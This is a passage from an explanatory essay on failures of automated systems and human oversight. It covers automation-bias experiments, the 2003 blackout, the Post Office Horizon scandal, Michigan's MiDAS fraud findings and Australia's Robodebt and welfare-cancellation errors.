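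Johnson and colleagues also did not estimate how much money anyone lost. An event that ends within a second can do only limited damage unless losses build up extremely fast. Knight lost an average of about $170,000 per second. Its losses reached $460 million because SMARS kept trading at machine speed during the much slower human search for the cause.

### Noticing without understanding

Alarms shorten only the time to notice. NATS's engineers received theirs at once in 2023, but it still took hours to find the cause.

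Diagnosis is slow partly because the symptoms often appear in a different part of the system from the error. Knight's staff saw the unwanted shares in an account that several systems used, and Microsoft's engineers saw heavy load on servers that had not yet failed. Before the market opened, 97 messages naming the faulty function went to people at Knight who had no reason to think them important, and nobody used the messages to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

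Recent changes can also mislead engineers. At Knight, the latest change was an obvious suspect and was involved, but the fault was on the one server that had not received it. At Microsoft, the faulty change was more than three months old and had worked until the day of the failure.

People can sometimes stop a system before they understand what is wrong with it. Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market as soon as staff saw the unexplained positions. At $10 million a minute, even a one in ten chance that the trades were a mistake would have meant an expected loss of $1 million for each minute of waiting, so disconnecting would have been worthwhile unless it cost the firm more than that. The SEC criticised Knight for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

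Switching a system off limits the harm only if stopping is safer than carrying on. Microsoft could not limit the harm by switching off its gateway, because the loss of the gateway had cut people off from their email. At NATS, the flight-plan program had already stopped itself, which caused the disruption. With systems like these, people have to restore the service, and to do that they usually need to understand the fault at least partly.

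The Flash Crash shows that pausing trading can help halt a fall in prices before anyone knows its cause. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's computers automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover. The SEC and CFTC published their explanation almost five months later.

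## How well people catch the errors of automation

Organisations often employ someone to watch an automated system and take over if it goes wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at this job. The paper dealt mainly with industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. Most of the time, the operator watches a process that is running well, but when something happens that the designers did not foresee, the operator has to deal with it. These rare cases are harder than the routine ones, and automation has removed the routine work from which operators used to learn how the process behaves.

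Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has only monitored the process for months may be as clumsy as a beginner when taking control. Knowledge of the process fades too, because people remember best what they use often. An operator also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. People who controlled plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but someone who takes over in an emergency may have only seconds. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time relied on skills that operators had gained from manual control, and that later operators would not have those skills.

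Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. The usual answer is an automatic alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Keeping a written log does not solve the problem, because operators can copy down numbers without taking them in. If engineers installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and from more information than a person can, nobody can check each decision as it happens. The operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable, which is little protection against plausible wrong answers.

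Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide the fault until it is out of control. She thought failures that unfold within seconds required a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Operators of the most reliable systems need the most training because they get the least practice, which makes these systems expensive to staff.

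### Watching a steady system

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies. Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of it in two experiments, reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four sessions of 30 minutes. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that the routine missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, and for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes.

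After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with the changing one. Some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so predictable behaviour, as well as a good record, may make people stop checking.

When people only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine was constant or not. This suggests that people with other work missed failures because their attention was on that work, even though they were able to spot them. The result partly supports Bainbridge, although 30-minute sessions barely test her claim about longer watches. It also suggests that employers lose much of the benefit of a human monitor if they give the monitor other tasks, as they often do to justify the cost of automating.

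A fixed-rule system performs consistently. NATS's flight-plan program had worked for years before it failed, so its engineers had far more reason to relax than anyone in a two-hour experiment.

### Following the computer against the instruments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in 1999 that compared people with and without an automated aid. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, press a button as they passed points on a map, and respond when a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. These students heard beforehand that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right.

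There were 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six of them and a false prompt for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events (41 per cent), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3 per cent). Students with the aid also obeyed an average of 3.92 of the six false prompts (65 per cent), even though the instruments in front of them contradicted the aid. Almost a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

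Yet the students with the aid did better overall. The table's figures for the 12 events come from subtracting the other two averages that Skitka reports.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events for which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events for which it was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

With the aid, participants gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12. If all mistakes are equally serious, the aid was worth having. But if a mistake on one of those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary one, the aid did more harm than good. In aviation or medicine, the difference could easily be larger than that.

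The 12 events and the other 88 are not perfectly comparable. Students without the aid got nearly all of the 12 right but only 82 per cent of the 88, perhaps because Skitka scored some of the 12 more leniently. For the six unannounced events, any response counted as noticing, even a wrong one. The comparison between 41 and 3 per cent is still fair, because students with and without the aid faced the same events under the same scoring.

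The students who used the aid guessed that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Because they underestimated its reliability, blind trust does not explain very well why they followed it when it was wrong. Warning people that a system makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check it.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed professional pilots a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down anyway, although they wrote afterwards that the message alone was not enough evidence and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a separate experiment, 75 per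 cent of crews with an automatic checklist shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of crews with a paper one.

People may follow wrong automated advice even after looking at evidence against it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, asked students to manage faults in a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed them automatically. Some students accepted a wrong diagnosis without looking at all the relevant readings. Others looked at the contradictory readings and discounted them, and some seem to have looked at the readings without taking them in. In earlier experiments with the same simulation, between 21 and 75 per cent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. People who had seen the aid fail during training were less likely to accept its diagnoses unchecked, so showing operators real failures may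 work better than telling them to be careful.

Newer systems have not removed the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored about 85 per cent. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 percentage points lower. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI that covered how to evaluate its output.

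### Taking over after a breakdown

When an automated system stops altogether, the operator has to do its work by hand. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *Out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, studied this with a navigation task and an expert system. When the expert system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions on their own. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of understanding largely to people passively receiving results instead of actively working them out. People who had kept more control over the task lost less understanding.

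This suggests that a breakdown should do more harm when the degree of automation is higher. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, call this the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. They base it on a 2014 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones) by three of them and another researcher. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation.

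The meta-analysis ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated, ranked the results, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means that the result always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
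| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| How hard people found the work | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to make routine work better and easier but recovery worse. Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers had to work with rankings, and the scores measure how consistent the effects were but not how large.

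They also looked for the point on the scale where the harm grows. In the six experiments that compared systems on either side of the line between analysing information and choosing an action, the score for routine performance rose to +0.68 and the score for recovery fell to −0.90. The researchers argued that this happens because people have to keep understanding the situation when they choose the action themselves, but not when they receive a recommendation. They advised designers to leave operators some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious.

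The figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of those six experiments measured manual recovery. Both came from Manzey's laboratory in Berlin and used the same life-support simulation, one with 56 engineering students and the other with 32. The average for the other seven recovery experiments is only about −0.17.

Manzey and colleagues compared three versions of an automated aid. The first only diagnosed faults, the second also listed what to do, and the third carried out the repairs once the student approved them. Students had trouble working by hand again only after using the third version. This suggests that people can receive recommendations without losing their skill as long as they still carry out the steps themselves. However, students accepted wrong diagnoses about equally often with all three versions, so less automation did not protect them from bad advice.

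An earlier experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe found the opposite of the lumberjack effect. The most automated system in that experiment repaired the fault by itself unless the operator vetoed the repair within a fixed time. Operators who used this system recovered better after a breakdown, apparently because they spent more time checking the diagnosis. The result is hard to interpret because the veto period put them under different time pressure from the other operators.

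### Professional operators

Most of this evidence comes from students who had learned an artificial task a few hours earlier. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used other participants, and that one of those four tested military personnel on work unlike their own. More automation improved routine performance in just one of the four. Only one, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery after a breakdown, and it found that more automation had no effect.

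Jamieson and Skraaning studied operators in realistic simulators for about 20 years, mostly at a Norwegian research reactor project, and found that models based on the degree of automation rarely predicted what the operators did. They argue that a real control room has no single degree of automation because it contains many automatic devices, which operators switch on in different combinations. Several airlines abandoned policies based on fixed levels of automation for the same reason.

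Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect directly in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. The crews carried out test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. They handled plant faults about equally well in every condition, and their situation awareness improved with more automation.

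Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer support kept working. A working aid might well help people deal with a broken valve, but that reveals little about what happens when the aid itself fails or gives wrong instructions. The study also had no measure of routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off. It had only eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to detect a difference. The measure of awareness tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The operators reported feeling more out of touch when the automation did more.

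The objection about the valve is the strongest, at least on how well people catch a system's own errors. But it leaves the meta-analysis with very little evidence about professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unknown whether the effect applies in real workplaces.

The evidence that professionals follow wrong advice is better. Besides the pilots who shut down a healthy engine, Manzey and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. Both aids tested helped when they were right, but when the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though the pilots could feel from the aircraft's movements that something did not fit. Performance dropped more with the aid that recommended an action than with the one that only identified the icing.

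### The 2003 blackout

All these experiments gave people accurate instruments that they could have checked. Operators of part of the North American power grid had much less to check on the afternoon of 14 August 2003, when a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traced the blackout's start to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid.

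Just after 2.14 p.m., FirstEnergy's control-room software stopped issuing alarms. Two processes had accessed the same data at the same moment, a race condition like the one at AWS, and the alarm program had gone into an endless loop. The operators relied on alarms to learn of changes on the grid, and a screen with no new alarms looked the same as it would have if the grid were stable.

The server that ran the alarm program failed at 2.41. A backup took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff to the server failures. The staff restarted the main server but did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working, and the operators did not know that the alarms had failed.

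Between 3.05 and 3.41, three major power lines sagged into trees and switched off. People outside the control room noticed problems first. A neighbouring utility had telephoned as early as 2.32 about a line that had briefly failed, and other callers later reported odd voltages. The operators compared these calls with their own screens, which showed nothing wrong, and did not act. At about 3.42 they realised that the alarms had failed. A fourth major line switched off at 4.05, and the collapse spread across the region in less than ten minutes. The task force thought that cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 4.05 might have prevented the collapse.

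More attentive operators could have questioned the lack of alarms or taken the callers more seriously. But Bainbridge had asked 20 years earlier who would notice if an alarm system failed, and FirstEnergy had no reliable way to tell. Its operators got no warning from their system, whereas Knight Capital's staff got warning emails but did not read them. Bainbridge suggested installing "alarms on alarms" where necessary. For example, the alarm program could send a regular signal to a separate device, which would sound a buzzer if the signal stopped.

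A manager at GE Energy, the supplier, told the news site SecurityFocus in 2004 that the software had run for more than three million hours before the error first appeared. At 99 per cent confidence, that record rules out only rates above about one failure in 650,000 hours.

### The Post Office and Horizon

FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their system had failed. In the British Post Office scandal, many people noticed that something was wrong but could not get the organisation or the courts to believe them.

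The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The branches were run by subpostmasters, who were mostly self-employed and whose contracts required them to cover certain losses. If a branch held less cash than Horizon's accounts showed, the Post Office demanded the difference and often prosecuted the subpostmaster. Some of the missing money had never existed. At Dalmellington in Scotland in 2015, a screen froze while a subpostmaster was recording a transfer of £8,000. The subpostmaster pressed the key again several times, Horizon recorded the transfer four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

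Subpostmasters were in a good position to notice such errors because they counted the cash themselves, but they could see only their own branch's figures and could not inspect the program. Many later testified that the Post Office had told them nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. The Post Office and Fujitsu could have compared complaints across thousands of branches, which would have made it much less plausible that each shortfall was an isolated case of theft or carelessness.

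The Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's faulty computer system. A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal. He also found that some senior and junior Post Office employees knew, or at least should have known, that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate".

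Automation bias alone cannot explain this. The students in Skitka's experiment gained nothing by following a false prompt, but the Post Office recovered money from subpostmasters and protected the reputation of a system its whole business depended on. It also received warnings from hundreds of people over many years, whereas the students had seconds to decide.

The reversal rate did not help detect the errors either, because few decisions are reversed until someone seriously re-examines the cases, as reviewers in Michigan eventually did with automated findings of benefit fraud. Courts in England overturned almost no Horizon convictions until December 2020, and Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

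### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made the errors harder to expose. Under a 1984 act, prosecutors could use a computer record as evidence only if they could show that the computer had been working properly. The Post Office objected that prosecutions might fail on a technicality. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the rule in 1997, and it ended in 2000, just as Horizon was coming into use. Courts have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

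A defendant can rebut the presumption, but whoever runs the system usually holds the evidence needed to do so. A subpostmaster who suspected an error in Horizon would have needed its error logs and records of similar complaints, which only the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on possible changes. It doubted that a different presumption would have saved the subpostmasters. In a statement quoted by BCS, the British professional body for computing, the ministry blamed "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It also warned that requiring proof for every computer record could slow down trials, many of which now involve text messages or other digital material.

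The present rule lets a prosecutor say nothing about a system's reliability until the defence finds a specific reason to doubt it. Under the 1984 rule, the Post Office would at least have had to state that Horizon was working properly, and somebody would have had to answer for that statement. The ministry is right that a dishonest prosecutor could hide faults under either rule.

In February 2026 the law reform charity JUSTICE briefed Parliament on an amendment that would have set new conditions for using computer evidence in criminal trials (*Victims and Courts Bill*, 2026). The House of Lords debated the issue on 10 March. The official record, Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), shows that Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, expected the minister to deal with it through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, rather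 than the bill. He welcomed this but complained that it would leave the presumption in place.

Lord Beamish spoke in the same debate about Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program that ran from floppy disks. The first appeal against a Capture conviction was on its way to the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the outcome. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone in such a position could prove that a system had made a mistake without proper access to it, and she urged the government to review the presumption more thoroughly later.

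## Benefit and debt decisions with the human check removed

In the Horizon cases, subpostmasters had to disprove computer-generated figures. Benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia put far more people in that position when they used programs to accuse claimants of fraud or debt before staff had reviewed the cases. Michigan provides better evidence of the effect of removing staff review, because the state later re-examined findings its system had issued both with and without it.

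### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated its search for fraud when it was short of money. Carr notes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3 per cent in the recession, and that by 2010 the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for over three years.

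From October 2013 the agency used a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System). According to Kruth's *New unemployment system flags more fraud, but advocates say many are innocent*, MiDAS compared what claimants had reported with what their employers had reported. When the two did not match, it flagged the case and could issue a finding of fraud without anyone looking at it. A mismatch is weak evidence of fraud because the employer may have made a mistake or the claimant may have misunderstood a question, and neither record shows whether anyone meant to deceive the agency.

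The penalty for fraud was four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. After that, the agency could take the money from their wages and tax refunds without going to court. In 2014 it recorded over 26,000 cases of fraud, more than five times its yearly average.

One of the accused was George Patterson, who had kept a ledger of his jobs and benefit payments. The agency told him he owed $18,000. He spent $2,000 on a lawyer, and a judge found no evidence of fraud. The agency then accused him again over the same period. David Vela, an electrician, learned of the finding against him only when the agency began taking a quarter of his pay each week. It had sent the notice to the wrong address two years earlier. The agency kept taking his wages in the months before his hearing, and a judge then cleared him too.

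The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The Associated Press (2017) reported that it later agreed, in a federal lawsuit, to stop collecting money from people accused under the old system unless staff had reviewed their cases individually.

### The reversal rates

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93 per cent of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from an early review that Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had requested. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the system had flagged 53,633 cases. By then, reviewers had examined 22,427 that the computer had decided by itself. They upheld 1,462 and overturned 20,965, or 93 per cent, as the Associated Press reported in January 2017.

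The final review was much larger, covering 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The reversal counts in the table are calculated from the agency's percentages.

| | Computer only | Referred to an investigator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 | 62,784 |
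| Reversal rate | 85% | 44% | 70% |
| Approximate number reversed | 34,200 | 9,900 | 44,100 |

If the 22,427 cases in the early review all belong to the computer-only group, reviewers reversed about 13,200 of the group's other 17,800 cases, or 74 per cent. The figure of 93 per cent, which Carr gives as the system's error rate, was therefore right for the cases it covered but too high for computer-only findings as a whole.

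### How much difference the investigators made

The computer-only findings had a reversal rate 41 percentage points higher than those that went to an investigator. The investigators may not account for the whole difference, because their cases were not chosen at random. The agency's announcement gives no reason why only some cases went to an investigator. If the agency referred the most suspicious cases, their reversal rate would have been lower even if the investigators had contributed nothing. If it referred the most confusing ones, the investigators had a harder job, and the gap understates their effect.

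The boundary between the two groups is also unclear. In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency counted more than 20,000 computer-only cases and about 28,000 with "some level of staff involvement" (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Three months later the totals were 40,195 and 22,589, so the agency must have added cases, reclassified some, or both.

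Excluding the additional 4,955 cases settled on appeal matters less. Even if judges had overturned every finding by an investigator and upheld every finding by the computer, the outcome that would shrink the gap most, the gap would still have been about 30 percentage points.

The review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it also left out any that investigators had examined and dropped. It could therefore miss many of the wrong accusations that investigators prevented. Suppose that 100 cases are flagged and 85 are not fraud. If the computer decides them all, it makes 100 fraud findings, and reviewers later reverse 85 per cent. If investigators instead drop 73 of the 85 innocent cases and keep the 15 guilty ones, 27 findings remain, of which reviewers reverse 12, or 44 per cent. These reversal rates match Michigan's, but the investigators in this example prevented 86 per cent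 of the wrong accusations. Estimating the share that Michigan's investigators prevented would require the number of cases they dropped.

Claimants could still owe money after the agency reversed a fraud finding. According to the agency, most of these claimants had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The 85 per cent is therefore the share of computer-only cases in which the fraud accusation failed, not the share in which the original payment was correct. The difference between fraud and an honest mistake still mattered a great deal to claimants because the penalty was so large.

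On this evidence, investigators probably helped, but the size of their effect is unknown, and they were certainly not a reliable check. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41 per cent of the agency's decisions in the cases that came before them. A high rate is unsurprising in those cases, because people tend to appeal decisions they think are wrong. But the investigators' fraud findings were reversed at a slightly higher rate, even though nobody had appealed against them.

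### A faulty rule that staff shared

Interim figures from May 2017 help explain why investigators missed so much. By then reviewers had examined 14,454 of the cases with staff involvement and reversed 6,872, or 47.5 per cent. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a quarter. Someone who earned wages in January and lost the job in February would then appear to have kept working through March while claiming benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages.

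Averaging caused about 4,950 of the reversals. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20 per cent (1,924 out of 9,506). Averaging was a common-cause failure, like a fault shared by identical backup computers. An investigator who averaged the wages as the program did would reach the same wrong answer, however carefully they checked the arithmetic. Automation bias may have made investigators accept some of the computer's findings too easily, but an investigator without that bias would still have gone wrong by following the agency's rule.

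Investigators could have caught many of these errors by finding out what the person had earned each week. In another 15 per cent of the reversals, reviewers contacted the claimant and learned something the agency had not known. In 7.5 per cent, the information had arrived after the original decision and was already on file. In 5 per cent, there had been no overpayment.

The use of averaging also casts some doubt on the agency's statement that most people had been overpaid. Reviewers reversed a finding based on averages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often did not. Without one, nobody had established what the claimant earned in any particular week, so nobody could tell whether the claimant had been overpaid.

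The agency said in August 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost their homes or gone bankrupt, according to Carr.

### Robodebt

Australia used income averaging in a national debt-recovery scheme that became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015. A public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former judge, published its report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, in July 2023. The report concluded that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful.

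Before Robodebt, the department already used computers to compare its records with income data from the tax office, but staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. To find out whether there was a debt, compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and used legal powers to get information from employers, according to a passage from the commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces.

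Robodebt made the tax data the main evidence of a recipient's earnings, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it. Recipients were given an income figure and a period of employment that might not match the dates they had worked. If they did not provide details that contradicted the figure, the system automatically raised a debt against them, possibly with a 10 per cent penalty.

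Robodebt treated a person's failure to reply as grounds for a debt, whereas previously an officer had to confirm the person's earnings before establishing one. But people may fail to reply because they have moved, are ill or no longer have the records. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* notes that recipients who disagreed might have to find old bank statements or get payslips from former employers. The letters did not explain how the program had calculated the debt, and they omitted the compliance helpline's telephone number.

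### How averaging creates a debt

An invented example with a simplified benefit rule shows what averaging could do. The benefit is A$600 a fortnight. A recipient can earn A$150 a fortnight with no reduction, and each dollar above that reduces the benefit by 50 cents. Mia earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and correctly receives A$600 in each.

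1. Mia's tax record shows that she earned A$26,000 in the year.
2. The program divides this by 26 and concludes that she earned A$1,000 every fortnight.
3. That is A$850 above the limit, so the program reduces her benefit by A$425, to A$175 a fortnight.
4. She received A$600 in each of 13 fortnights, so the program calculates a debt of 13 × A$425 = A$5,525. A 10 per cent penalty would bring it to A$6,077.50.

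Mia owes nothing. The program's arithmetic is correct, but a yearly total does not show when she earned the money. Two other people could have the same tax record and also claim for 13 fortnights, without declaring any income:

| How the person earned A$26,000 | True debt | Debt calculated from the average |
|---|---|---|
| All of it before claiming (Mia) | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
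| A$2,000 in each of the 13 benefit fortnights | A$7,800 | A$5,525 |

The program calculates the debt correctly only for the person with a steady income. It charges Mia for a debt she does not owe and undercharges the person who owes most. Fortnightly payslips would distinguish the three cases.

Many people claim benefits because their income has stopped or keeps changing, so the assumption of steady earnings was especially unsuited to them. Carney (2026) points out in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that government departments already held data contradicting this assumption.

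### What Robodebt cost, and what caused it

Robodebt raised 794,000 false or legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people, according to Carney. The government had to repay or write off A$1.751 billion, and a further settlement in 2025 raised the total to about A$2.4 billion. Part of that total was money the government had demanded but never received. The court that approved an earlier settlement in 2021 had been given figures of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts, of which the government had collected A$751 million from 381,000 people.

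Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016. But the government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely from averaged income, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

The commission considered that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". But the rule was also unlawful, and staff had sometimes averaged people's income before Robodebt. A clerk who followed the same rule would have calculated the same debt for Mia. Removing the officers mattered mainly because they used to ask employers and recipients for better information before deciding. It also let the department pursue a great many people without the staff time each investigation once required.

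Carney cites Paul Henman, who blames Robodebt on an "overly responsive" public service culture rather than a failure of technology. The long delay in stopping the scheme supports Henman's view, because officials could have ended the use of averages at any time after the first complaints, with or without a human check on each case.

### A discretion that the software left out

The Australian government took people out of a decision in Robodebt. Staff in another of the country's benefit systems could not make a new decision that Parliament had given them, because nobody had changed the software to allow it.

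The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or fail to do other required tasks. At the last stage, a person loses their payments for at least four weeks and has to apply again. Under the original law, an official "must" impose this penalty if someone had persistently failed to meet the requirements without a reasonable excuse. In April 2022 Parliament changed "must" to "may", and staff also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example when a job seeker had missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

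The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, continued to decide only whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, the official recorded the failure and the system immediately cancelled the payment, without anyone considering whether to cancel it.

The mistake began when staff assumed that someone else understood the system. Policy staff at the employment department, which was responsible for the law, thought its lawyers knew how the automation worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording would mean. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to meet. The department replied that the change was meant to support existing processes, and Services Australia raised no further concerns.

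The department later tested whether new software followed its business rules, which still reflected the old law. The Ombudsman found no assurance that these tests compared the software with the current law.

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023, while advising on something else. The department received draft legal advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people. If the cancellations occurred at a steady rate, about 350 came after the lawyers' first warning.

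The department's compensation decisions roughly indicate what human judgement might have changed. It chose to compensate only people who would have kept their payments if staff had used the discretion lawfully. By December 2025 it had recommended compensation for 651 people, or 68 per cent of those affected. That share may be too high if reviewers who knew they were correcting a mistake were more lenient than officials were at the time, or too low because they had to work from old records and some people could no longer prove their past circumstances. The Ombudsman thought the approach unfair, partly because it left people to find evidence that was sometimes more than three years old.

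Many of the people affected by the cancellations already faced disadvantages. Indigenous Australians made up 46 per cent of those affected but only 16 per cent of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness.

More human involvement would not have solved all the problems. At earlier stages, government contractors decide whether job seekers had a valid reason for missing a requirement, and the Ombudsman found that officials overturned many of these decisions. Fixes to two earlier software errors also introduced a third, which led to 99 wrongful penalties against 73 people. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte finished a review of the whole system and could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound.

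The number of people affected may also be far higher than 964. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group, estimates that about 310,000 people had payments unlawfully cancelled between 2020 and 2024, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026). The Ombudsman acknowledged concerns about cancellations under another part of the law, but the two investigations focused on the missing discretion.

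Some of the paused penalties returned on 26 October 2026. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that the department promised "necessary IT changes" and better guidance and training. Welfare and legal groups replied in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* (The Antipoverty Centre, 2026) that the department had not shown how it would prevent further unlawful decisions. They said officials had cancelled more than 80,000 payments under these rules in one year before the pause.

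### The case for automation

Benefit agencies have good reasons to automate. Checking a claim by hand takes time, and many overpayments are small. The University of Queensland cites an estimate that more than 860,000 Australian benefit recipients had an average debt of A$1,400 between 2010 and 2013. The total was about A$1.2 billion, but an agency that investigates each case by hand may decide that many of these debts are not worth pursuing. Slow human decisions also harm claimants. The Antipoverty Centre says that people seeking help with unfair penalties routinely wait more than three hours on the phone.

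Programs are also consistent. Two officials may decide the same facts differently, whereas a program with the right rule will treat both claimants alike. A program's errors can be easier to correct than different mistakes made by hundreds of clerks, because reviewers can search for a single rule. Reviewers in Michigan could look for every finding that relied on averaged wages, and Australian officials could identify all 964 people whose payments the system had cancelled without considering the discretion.

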